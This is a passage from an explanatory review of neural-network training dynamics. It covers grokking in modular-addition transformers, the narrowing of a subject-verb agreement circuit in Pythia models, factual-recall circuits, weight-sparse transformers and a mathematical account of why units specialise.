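A second transformer that Hoogland and colleagues trained did narrow in other ways. It had about 50,000 weights and learned to infer a linear relationship from examples in its input. Late in training, many of the weights that scale its final representation went to zero, so its output depended on only a handful of dimensions. Its estimated complexity fell at the same time. It kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. This resembles the efficient but inflexible expertise that proponents of the broad-to-narrow pattern describe.

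## Can the change from a diffuse to a compact solution be watched in full?

Yes, researchers have watched the full change in at least one small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) followed a transformer as it went from memorising sums to calculating them with a method they could write out step by step. By the end, the solution was compact in that the network's answers depended on only ten directions in its activations. But the network had not come to rely on a few neurons, since about 85% of its neurons followed the new method closely.

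### Generalising long after memorising

The experiment builds on a discovery by Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of mathematical tables. One table covered division modulo 97, which uses only the numbers 0 to 96 and starts again at 0 after 96. The network saw half of the entries during training. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

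The network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other entries until about step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. The researchers named this delayed generalisation "grokking".

### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues studied addition modulo 113, where 100 + 20 gives 7. Their transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, using the whole training set at every step.

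The trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by combining rotations. It does this on several circles at once, each with its own frequency $k$, which sets how far around the circle each number is from the next:

1. The network turns each number $a$ into an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and stores the angle's sine and cosine.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers add the two angles, $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, using the identities
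$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha \cos\beta - \sin\alpha \sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha + \beta) = \sin\alpha \cos\beta + \cos\alpha \sin\beta$$
3. For every possible answer $c$, the output weights calculate $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is 1 if $c$ is correct and lower otherwise.
4. The network adds up these scores over its frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. At frequency 1, each number is a seventh of a turn (about 51.4°) from the next, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. The first identity gives the cosine of this angle as $(-0.22)(-0.90) - (-0.97)(-0.43) = -0.22$, and the second gives its sine as 0.97.

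Using three frequencies, the possible answers score as follows:

| Answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | -0.22 | -0.90 | -0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | -0.22 | -0.90 | 0.62 | -0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | -0.90 | 0.62 | -0.22 | -0.5 |

The real network relied on five of the 56 distinct frequencies available to it: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. The same wrong answer scores -0.99 at frequency 35, so using both frequencies separates it from the correct answer much better.

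Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by ablation. Removing any of the five key frequencies from the network's output made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else improved them, reducing the loss by 70%. Each frequency needs one direction for its sine and one for its cosine, so the five frequencies account for the ten directions. Keeping only these directions in the neurons' activations halved the loss, and removing them left the network worse than guessing. But when Li, Agrawal and colleagues kept only the ten leading directions in Pythia-1B, its answers to science questions were no better than chance.

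Different neurons had also specialised in different frequencies. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activation, and for 44 of these it was frequency 14. The activation of each of these neurons still rose and fell across the whole table of sums.

### Three phases

Once the researchers knew the key frequencies, they could go back to earlier checkpoints and look for them. They defined two progress measures, which track how far the network has got with a solution before its behaviour changes:

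- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the rotation method starts to work.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are missing. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so removing five should do them little harm. Excluded loss therefore rises when the network stops relying on memorised answers and starts to use the rotation method.

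Together they divide the run into three phases:

| Steps | Phase | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Begins to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The network therefore learned most of its new method during the long period when its test results hardly changed. The memorised solution probably still interfered with its answers to unseen sums. During cleanup, the embedding and output weights became much more concentrated in a few frequencies, and the sum of the squared weights dropped sharply.

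The phases overlap. Excluded loss rose during circuit formation, so the network was already relying less on memorised answers before cleanup began. Four more runs, started from different random weights, went through the same three phases. All four finished memorising at around step 1,400, but they differed in their key frequencies and in when the later phases came.

This also limits how useful progress measures are for forecasting. Nanda and colleagues had to finish training the network before they knew which frequencies to look for, and they had no general way to predict when test performance would jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

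### Why the compact solution wins

By step 1,400 the network already gets its training examples right, so it isn't obvious why it should change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the reason is weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. They write the total loss as

$$L = L_{pred} + \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

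where $L_{pred}$ is the prediction error, $\lVert \theta \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the decay. The prediction error keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in correct answers, which usually requires larger weights. A circuit is more efficient if it reaches the same confidence with smaller weights.

Suppose a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit are equally confident on the training examples, but the squared weights add up to 400 in the memorising circuit and 100 in the generalising one. If $\gamma$ is 0.001, the penalties are 0.2 and 0.05. Gradient descent can then lower the total loss by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one, even though every training answer is already correct.

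A generalising circuit that is more efficient than memorisation causes grokking only if it is also slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two ready-made solutions whose strength and learning speed they could control. The simulation grokked when the generalising solution was efficient and slow to learn. When that solution was less efficient than memorisation, test loss never fell, and when both solutions were equally fast to learn, there was no delay. The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but its solutions were lookup tables, so it can't explain why a real generalising circuit takes longer to learn, which Varma and colleagues leave as an open question.

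*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) supports part of this account. It proves that after memorisation, gradient descent in effect minimises the size of the weights while still fitting the training data perfectly. The proof holds in the limit of very small learning rates and very weak weight decay.

### Predictions about dataset size

A memorising circuit has to store every new training example, so it should need larger weights as the dataset grows. A generalising circuit already handles new examples, so its weights should not need to grow. Varma and colleagues inferred that the two are equally efficient at some critical dataset size, and that a network trained on less data than this should memorise. They tested four predictions on addition modulo 113.

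The researchers trained some networks on random answers, so that these networks could only memorise. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, while networks that generalised did not. Efficiency, meaning the confidence a network reaches with weights of a given size, also varied a lot between runs with different starting weights.

Researchers took a network that had learned the whole table and kept training it on only part of the table. When that part was below a certain size, the network "ungrokked", meaning it went back to memorising, and its test accuracy fell to almost zero. As predicted, the outcome changed sharply around that size.

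According to the theory, the critical size depends on the relative efficiency of the circuits, so the strength of weight decay shouldn't matter as long as there is some. Test accuracy after ungrokking was indeed almost identical at different strengths.

Near the critical number of training examples, a network might end up with a mixture of the two solutions and generalise only partly, which is called semi-grokking. In 200 runs, each using between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples, at least six networks clearly did this. One of them reached a test accuracy of 83%.

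Ungrokking is the most convincing of these results, because the researchers predicted it and the network lost its ability without seeing any new examples. It also shows that a compact solution isn't necessarily permanent. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence, since the theory allowed it but didn't require it.

### How much depends on the settings?

The long delay appears only when data is scarce, but not too scarce. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on 30% to 50% of the table grokked. Those trained on 10% or 20% hadn't generalised after 40,000 steps. Those trained on 60% or more generalised immediately and still ended up with the rotation method, so a network can reach a compact solution without a long period of memorisation.

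Power and colleagues measured how quickly the delay before generalisation grows as training data is removed, using a network that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. When the network saw 25% to 30% of the table of combinations, removing one percentage point of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. This complicates the comparison of grokking with 10,000 hours of practice (discussed in a later section), because more varied examples can remove the need for most of the extra training.

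Weight decay has a strong effect too, but the right amount depends on the network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that every run on addition modulo 31 grokked with moderate weight decay, while none of the five runs without it grokked within 15,000 passes through the data. With too much decay, networks couldn't fit the training examples. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network with about 12,000 weights, trained on addition modulo 10, grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0.

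Not every way of discouraging memorisation leads to grokking. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, some networks still grokked. None did with an L1 penalty, which penalises the total size of the weights and tends to push many of them to zero. The researchers speculate that the rotation method needs its calculations spread over many neurons, which dropout and weight decay encourage and the L1 penalty discourages. If so, forcing a network to use fewer neurons can prevent it from finding a solution with fewer frequencies.

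### Grokking without weight decay

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because some networks grok without it. Power and colleagues used none in the run that took nearly a million steps. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account is therefore incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent may also favour efficient circuits, though more weakly than weight decay does.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) gives weight decay a different role. Once a network fits its training data, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its outputs, until rounding errors can stop it from learning further. Weight decay counteracts this scaling, but so does a modified form of gradient descent that avoids the delay before generalisation. These errors help explain why some runs never generalise, but they don't obviously account for ungrokking below a critical dataset size. Weight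 decay could both keep the network learning and favour the efficient circuit.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer a more general explanation. In "lazy" training, the network fits the data while its internal features stay almost fixed. Its output then follows the approximation

$$f(w, x) \approx f(w_0, x) + \nabla_w f(w_0, x) \cdot (w - w_0)$$

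where $w_0$ is the starting weights and $\nabla_w f$ is how the output responds to small changes in them. In "rich" training, the features themselves change. If the initial features suit the task badly, a lazy network can fit its training examples but has to change its features before it can generalise. Grokking is the delay between the two.

One of their examples was a two-layer network that learned addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. It grokked while its weights grew, whereas the weights in Nanda and colleagues' network shrank. They could also control the delay by multiplying a network's output by a constant, because a larger constant makes training lazier. In a copy of Nanda and colleagues' transformer, reducing the constant eliminated the delay.

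Starting with larger weights also makes training lazier, which would explain an earlier result. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) made networks grok on images, text and molecules, removed the delay on mathematical tasks, and attributed grokking to the size of the weights. Kumar and colleagues produced the same effects on images without changing the size of the initial weights, so weight size appears to be only one way to control the delay.

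The two explanations can be combined. Slow feature learning could explain why the generalising circuit takes longer to form, and efficiency could explain why it replaces the memorising circuit when there is weight decay. But the case with growing weights shows that grokking doesn't require weights to fall. The causal relationship between weight size and delayed generalisation remains unclear, according to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025).

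### Larger models

A delay in a larger model wouldn't by itself show that a compact circuit had replaced a memorised solution. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking even in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of its inputs and has no hidden layers in which a circuit could form. To establish what changed, researchers need to look inside the model, as Nanda and colleagues did.

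Language models also usually train with less repetition, seeing most passages only once or a few times during pretraining. When Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences with repeated sections, using new sequences at every step, induction heads formed abruptly, but performance on training and test data improved together. The model grokked only when they limited it to 512 examples. Pretraining is usually closer to the first case.

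Varma and colleagues expect efficiency to matter in realistic models too, but they don't expect the same sharp switch. Modular addition has only two kinds of solution, a fast, inefficient one and a slow, efficient one. Language involves spelling, grammar, arithmetic and many other skills, whose circuits probably vary widely in speed and efficiency. The change may therefore be easier to detect in the circuit for a single skill, such as subject-verb agreement (covered in the next section), than in the model's overall loss.

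### Seed, amplification, cleanup

*Deep learning and precipitation reactions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes a similar sequence for circuits in general. Training starts with many weak detectors that happen to match patterns in the data. The most useful detectors grow fastest, and then weight decay or noise removes redundant ones. The essay compares this to crystals, which start as tiny clusters, grow, and rearrange themselves. It says the first two stages seem universal, while the removal of redundant detectors is common but not universal.

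The proposal is plausible, and Nanda and colleagues also suspect that useful circuits grow from fragments present in the random starting weights. But the essay reports no new experiments and describes its argument as "somewhat non-rigorous". It also equates its stages with memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, although the first stages don't match. In the modular-addition network, the memorised solution competed with the rotation method rather than developing into it, and the network didn't use the key frequencies during memorisation.

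The essay's evidence comes partly from complexity measurements by Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, which it describes as rising slowly, then quickly, and then falling. But a fall in complexity doesn't necessarily mean that a network is removing redundant circuits. Hoogland and colleagues' small transformer had an unexplained fall in complexity before its induction heads formed.

*Two-phase perspective on deep learning dynamics* (de Mello Koch and Ghosh, 2025) proposes two phases instead of three, with fast fitting followed by slower compression. The proposal is based partly on the similar timing of grokking and the compression phase of the information bottleneck theory, but not every network shows that compression phase. Neither proposal specifies which seeds will survive. To test the three-stage version, researchers would have to identify candidate seeds at the earliest checkpoints, predict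 which ones will grow, and check whether removing them delays or prevents the finished circuit.

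## Does the circuit for a skill keep shrinking after a language model has learned it?

The circuit usually keeps shrinking for a while after the model learns the skill, but often stops before training ends. The best evidence comes from subject-verb agreement, which Pythia models learn in the first 2% of training. At that point, their preference for the right verb depends on several hundred neurons. By step 18,000 of 143,000, between 14 and 29 neurons account for the same share of the effect in nine of the eleven models studied. After that, the number falls in some models and rises in others. These figures count the neurons that this one task depends on, not the neurons that fire.

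### Measuring an agreement circuit

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues tracked subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B and in ten versions of Pythia-410M trained with different random seeds. The test sentences put a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors", so matching the verb to the nearest noun doesn't always work. Each sentence is paired with one that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural ("The guards near the doctors"). A model gets a pair right only if it ranks the correct verb above the incorrect one in both sentences.

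The agreement gap, $G$, measures how strongly the model favours the correct verb over the wrong one. It is the average natural logarithm of the ratio of the correct verb's probability to the wrong verb's. Pythia-1B ends training with a gap of 3.48, so it typically gives the correct verb about 32 times as much probability as the wrong one.

The researchers then intervene on a set of components, $C$, in two ways. To measure necessity, they replace the components' activations with averages over many sentences. To measure sufficiency, they replace them with the activations from the partner sentence:

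$$\text{Nec}(C) = \frac{G - G_{avg}}{G}, \qquad \text{Suff}(C) = \frac{G - G_{swap}}{G - G_{partner}}$$

$G_{avg}$ and $G_{swap}$ are the gaps after each replacement. $G_{partner}$ is the gap when the model reads the whole partner sentence but the researchers still score the original verb as correct, so it is normally negative.

For one circuit in Pythia-1B, averaging reduces the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, which makes the circuit 78% necessary. Swapping changes the gap to -2.29, compared with -3.48 for the partner sentence, so the circuit is 83% sufficient. "Sufficient" here means that changing these components is enough to change the answer, though they may not be able to produce it without the rest of the network.

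To count neurons, the researchers rank them by relevance patching (RelP), which multiplies each neuron's activation by an estimate of how strongly the gap responds to it. They consider only activations at the subject, such as "guard". If $C_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked neurons, then

$$k_{50} = \min\{k : \text{Nec}(C_k) \geq 50\% \text{ and } \text{Suff}(C_k) \geq 50\%\}$$

Testing every $k$ would take too long, so they test powers of two and estimate the values in between.

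### From hundreds of neurons to dozens

Up to step 512, the models preferred singular verbs whatever the subject was, and none got even 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000, the ten smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9%, and Pythia-1B had reached 99.0%. The circuits kept changing long after that:

| $k_{50}$ at step | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
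| Pythia-1B | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| Pythia-410M, median of ten | 473 | 154 | 51 | 20 | 16 | 22 |
| Seed 1 | 462 | 170 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| Seed 9 | 472 | 154 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| Seed 3 (loss spike) | 491 | 68 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| Seed 4 (loss spike) | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

All eleven models ended with a lower $k_{50}$ than at step 2,000, which is good evidence that the effect became concentrated in fewer neurons. But most of the fall came in the first eighth of training. Between step 18,000 and the end, $k_{50}$ fell in five of the ten smaller models, stayed the same in one and rose in four. Loss spikes can explain only two of the four rises.

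The number of neurons in Pythia-1B's circuit also reversed direction, falling from 42 to 21 and then rising to 41. The researchers suggest that such rises may come from unstable estimates. But their method of estimating between powers of two can't be the only reason for this rise, because the figures imply that 32 neurons were enough at step 18,000 but not at step 50,000. Of the 21 neurons in the circuit at step 18,000, 20 were still in it at step 50,000 and 18 at the end of training.

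The models did not get better at the task as their circuits shrank. By the end of training, median accuracy had slipped to 91.7% in the smaller models, and Pythia-1B's accuracy had slipped to 94.8%. Pythia-1B's remaining errors involved a second noun of the opposite number, as in "The guard near the doctors are". The average gap grew slightly, so the models were no less confident on average. Bayazit and colleagues found that, over the same period, the features behind agreement in Pythia-1B changed from word pieces to grammatical categories. Neither study shows that one change caused the other.

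Even the early circuit's 555 neurons were only about 0.4% of the 131,072 in Pythia-1B's feed-forward layers, a much narrower start than the broad-to-narrow pattern describes. The results also can't show what happened before the model learned agreement, because the formula for necessity divides by a gap that was close to zero at that stage.

### A different head takes over

The neurons at the subject can affect the verb only if an attention head moves their information to the end of the sentence. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 did most of this early in training, but a head in layer 13 later took over. The table gives the lower of each head's necessity and sufficiency:

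| Step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

To find out which head a neuron's signal passed through, Yao and colleagues swapped the neuron's activation and measured the effect on the verb. They then repeated the swap while holding one head's output fixed. Any part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Many neurons stayed important throughout, but their signals changed route, passing through both heads for a time and then mostly through the one in layer 13.

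The new route might give the model more layers in which to process the head's output. Pythia-1B numbers its layers from 0 to 15, so two layers follow a head in layer 13 and none follow a head in layer 15. But the smaller models don't consistently shift to an earlier layer. The leading head changed in six of the ten, and the new one was in an earlier layer in three, a later layer in two and the same layer in one.

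In eight of the ten smaller models, the leading head also had a lower score at the end than at step 2,000. In seed 8, for example, it fell from 85.0% to 48.6%. Carrying the subject's number therefore became less concentrated in one head, even though another part of the same circuit narrowed: fewer neurons at the subject were needed for half of the effect. Pythia-1B changed in the opposite direction.

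A circuit's components and size can change during training while its algorithm remains stable. According to Yao and colleagues, Tigges and colleagues (2024) found this in Pythia when they traced the circuits for four tasks, including subject-verb agreement, at the level of whole heads and feed-forward layers. The handover in Pythia-1B is consistent with this, because a head carries the subject's number forward both before and after the change.

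### Eighteen neurons and one head

For the last checkpoint of Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues also built a compact circuit partly by hand. They started with 21 promising neurons and removed the three that mattered least. The remaining circuit works in three steps:

1. Ten neurons at the subject detect plural nouns. One of them has an average activation of 3.55 for plural nouns and about -0.1 for singular nouns and for other words.
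2. The head in layer 13 carries this signal to the end of the sentence. One direction in its 256-dimensional output accounts for nearly all of its effect.
3. Eight neurons in the last two layers adjust the probabilities of the verbs. Three favour the correct form and five oppose it. Ablating those five increases the agreement gap by about a quarter.

This is the circuit from the worked example, where it was 78% necessary and 83% sufficient. Using the same head with all the neurons in the relevant layers, about 6,000 times as many neurons, raises these figures only to 83% and 88%. The circuit also works on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, where it is 73% necessary and 82% sufficient. But it fails when an adverb comes just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often".

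The head alone accounts for most of the circuit's effect. It is 67% necessary and 68% sufficient, and the 18 neurons add 11 and 15 percentage points. The circuit leaves out the weaker head in layer 15, some neurons at the preposition, and the first feed-forward layer. Ablating that layer at the subject damages the model's predictions too broadly to isolate its role in agreement.

There is no hand-built circuit for an early checkpoint, so the number 18 can't show that anything shrank. A better comparison starts with the most important heads at each checkpoint and adds neurons to them. At step 2,000, adding the 16 highest-ranked neurons gave 12% of the increase in necessity and 18% of the increase in sufficiency that came from adding 1,024. By the end of training, those shares were 52% and 65%. This comparison doesn't depend on the 50% threshold, and it supports the finding that the effect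 became more concentrated.

### Loss spikes and the scaffold hypothesis

Van der Wal and colleagues identified two outlier runs, seeds 3 and 4. In each, $k_{50}$ jumped at the same time as a loss spike, near step 83,000 in seed 3 and step 123,000 in seed 4.

Seed 3 could still make verbs agree after the spike, but with different neurons. None of the 12 neurons in its circuit at step 50,000 were among the 30 in its final circuit. Seed 4 lost much of the ability and relearned it. Its final circuit of 255 neurons included only one of the 35 it had used at step 50,000.

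After the jump, seed 3's circuit shrank again. Yao and colleagues infer a general pressure towards smaller circuits, and suggest that training ended before seed 4's circuit could shrink. The renewed shrinking in seed 3 is useful evidence because it resembles a repeat of the experiment inside the same model, but it is only one case.

The researchers also hypothesise that a loose collection of features useful for agreement forms first, partly by chance, and then serves as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialised circuit. They haven't tested this. In Pythia-1B, all 21 neurons in the circuit at step 18,000 were already among the 42 at step 8,000. This fits the hypothesis, but it would also happen if the most useful neurons simply grew stronger and the others had never helped them develop. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by disabling the neurons that later drop out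 and checking whether the smaller circuit still forms.

Yao and colleagues compare the process with grokking. However, a grokking network gets much better at handling unseen examples late in training, while these models already handled new sentences well at step 2,000.

### Circuits for facts

A grammatical rule covers many sentences, but a model has to learn each fact separately. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied how models learn new facts by further training four existing language models on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, city, university, field of study and employer.

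The researchers estimated how much each connection between a model's components mattered for recalling the facts, and kept the most important ones as the circuit. They fixed the number of connections in advance, from 8,000 in the smallest model to 50,000 in the two largest, so the circuits couldn't shrink. But the importance could still become concentrated in fewer connections. The researchers measured this with the entropy of the connections' shares of the total importance. This entropy falls as a few connections account for more of the total.

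It fell in all four models, quickly at first and then more slowly. Ou and colleagues call the fast period formation, when the circuit takes shape, and the slow period optimisation, when the model improves the computations within it. The shift came after seven epochs in GPT-2 Small and four in GPT-2 Medium, but after only one in TinyLlama and Phi-1.5, so there is hardly any formation phase to observe in those two models.

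An experiment on GPT-2 Small further supports the distinction. The researchers took the connections identified at one checkpoint and tested them at all the others. Connections from after the turning point eventually performed 54% better, on average, than connections from before it. All these circuits improved only during the optimisation phase, so both the choice of connections and later changes within them mattered.

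In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2026), the circuits didn't settle in this way. The researchers trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights on updated Wikipedia pages and, after each epoch, extracted the circuit for naming a country's head of state. Most of the original connections dropped out in the first epoch, and the overlap with the original circuit kept falling. The circuits' performance rose and fell, much as the model's recall of the new facts did.

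When Mousavi and colleagues continued training for 100 epochs on a smaller set of pages, factual recall peaked at 37–38% between epochs 3 and 5, then dropped to about 20–23%. They conclude that training keeps overwriting the model's circuits for facts instead of strengthening a stable set of connections.

The overlap measurements are consistent with those of Ou and colleagues. Ou's team compared each circuit with the final one and found increasing similarity, whereas Mousavi's team compared each circuit with the original and found decreasing similarity. A model moving steadily from one circuit to another would produce both results. Limiting each circuit to a fixed number of connections can also exaggerate the turnover, because a small change in importance can push a connection across the cut-off.

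It is harder to explain why recall improved steadily in one study and fluctuated in the other. Updated facts might be less stable because a new head of state conflicts with the previous one the model learned, whereas facts about invented people don't conflict with anything it has learned. The method Mousavi and colleagues used, which adjusts only part of the attention layers, might also have contributed. Neither study tested these explanations.

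### Do different examples use the same circuit?

An average over many examples can make a circuit look more uniform than it is. To check this, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a separate circuit, $C_i$, for each of 1,000 examples of a task. They defined the task's circuit, $S_P$, as the components that appear in at least a fraction $P$ of these individual circuits, and measured reuse as

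$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. If each example's circuit has ten components, and eight of them belong to the task's circuit, reuse is 80%. It measures consistency between examples of one task, not how much different tasks share.

In OLMo-2-1B, reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens of pretraining and declined afterwards. The model therefore came to use a more varied set of components across examples of the same task, which fits poorly with the idea that a skill settles into one fixed circuit. But the model's accuracy on these tasks was around chance for most of training, so it may not have learned the skills. The tasks included arithmetic, logic and science questions, some of which vary much more in content than the agreement sentences.

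The overlap between an example's circuit and the task's circuit also depends on the level of detail. In five fully trained models, a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit when the researchers counted whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, and 3.9% when they counted individual neurons.

However, the larger components were not specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits, compared with 29.4 points for neuron circuits. So the same network can seem to have a stable but unspecialised circuit when researchers study larger components, and a specialised circuit that varies between examples when they study neurons.

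### How the method affects the size

The threshold can change both the size of a circuit and how much it seems to shrink. Suppose that 100 neurons each contribute 1% of an effect early in training. Later, five neurons contribute 10% each and 50 contribute 1% each. If the contributions add up, the number of neurons needed changes as follows:

| Share of the effect | Early | Late | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
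| 50% | 50 | 5 | 10-fold |
| 70% | 70 | 25 | 2.8-fold |
| 100% | 100 | 55 | 1.8-fold |

A low threshold counts mostly the strongest neurons, while a high one also counts the many weak ones. Yao and colleagues repeated their analysis at 30% and 70% and found broadly the same decline, but at 70%, Pythia-1B's count rose again at the final checkpoint. They think this is because the finished model relies more on neurons near the verb, which a count at the subject misses.

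$k_{50}$ also depends on how the neurons are ranked, and it is the smallest number of neurons only if they are ranked in the best order. Yao and colleagues compared two ways of calculating the scores in Pythia-1B, one of which also counted a neuron's effects through later feed-forward layers. The two lists shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. The small estimates late in training are therefore probably more reliable than the estimate of 555 neurons at step 2,000, which could be too high if useful neurons were ranked too low.

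Different discovery methods can disagree even more. Li and Subramani compared RelP with edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), the method used in both studies of factual circuits. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The circuits of heads and feed-forward layers found with the two methods for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while circuits found with EAP-IG for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A change of method could therefore look like a bigger reorganisation than a change of task.

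A circuit's size also depends on which units are counted. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani found circuits averaging 2,242 neurons or 226 sparse-autoencoder features, and ablating either kind did similar damage. As with activation ratios, trends within one study are therefore more informative than comparisons between studies.

### When engineers impose sparsity

Ordinary training doesn't produce the most compact circuits possible. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept from all the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limited activations, allowing about one in four to be non-zero.

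The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. They trained a set of on-off switches to remove as many units as possible while keeping the task's loss at a chosen level. The removed units were fixed at their average activation. At any given loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary, dense model that was about equally good at predicting code.

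Part of this difference comes from how circuit size is measured. Gao and colleagues count the non-zero weights connecting the remaining units. Between four channels and five neurons, a dense model has 20 connections, but a sparse one may have only five. The result shows that the sparse circuits are simpler to trace, not that they use 16 times fewer neurons.

The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another activates positively for a double mark and negatively for a single mark. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the copied signal determines the closing mark. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1B also detects a property, moves it and uses it to choose the output.

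Compact circuits can also have simple weaknesses. A sparse model chooses whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. In a long nested list, this average becomes too weak, and the model closes the list with one bracket instead of two. Dense models of similar ability make the same mistake, so the mistake isn't evidence that imposed sparsity makes a model less flexible.

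Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of similar ability, and making a model of fixed size sparser worsens its predictions. On more complex tasks, sparse models still spread some concepts over several units that also do other work. Ordinary training has no rule that removes weak connections, so a dense model can keep many of them if they help a little or do no harm.

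## Why does gradient descent make units specialise?

Gradient descent makes units specialise when a solution shared by all of them leaves errors that only units with different functions can remove. Small random differences between the units then grow until each has its own function. When units can share a function without increasing the error, the starting weights largely determine whether they specialise.

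Most of the evidence comes from networks simple enough to solve mathematically. The studies measure when a network learns each pattern in its data, how closely a unit's weights match one pattern, or how units divide the work. None tracks the activation ratio.

### Learning one pattern at a time

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) analysed a network with two layers of weights and no activation function. The network's prediction is $\hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_2 W_1 \mathbf{x}$, where the input $\mathbf{x}$ identifies an item, such as a canary, and the output lists the item's properties, such as whether it can fly.

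A standard technique, singular value decomposition, separates the links between items and properties into independent patterns called modes. One mode might distinguish animals from plants, for example, by linking animals to "can move" and plants to "has roots". Each mode has a strength, $s$, which is larger if the mode accounts for more of the data.

For a single mode, the network behaves like two weights in a chain, $w_1$ and $w_2$. Their product, $a = w_1 w_2$, is the amount of the mode that the network has learned, and learning is complete when $a = s$. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error and to the other weight:

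$$\tau \frac{dw_1}{dt} = w_2 (s - a), \qquad \tau \frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_1 (s - a)$$

Here $\tau$ sets the timescale, and is longer when the learning rate is lower. If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, so $w_1^2 = w_2^2 = a$. The product rule then gives

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = (w_1^2 + w_2^2)(s - a) = 2a(s - a)$$

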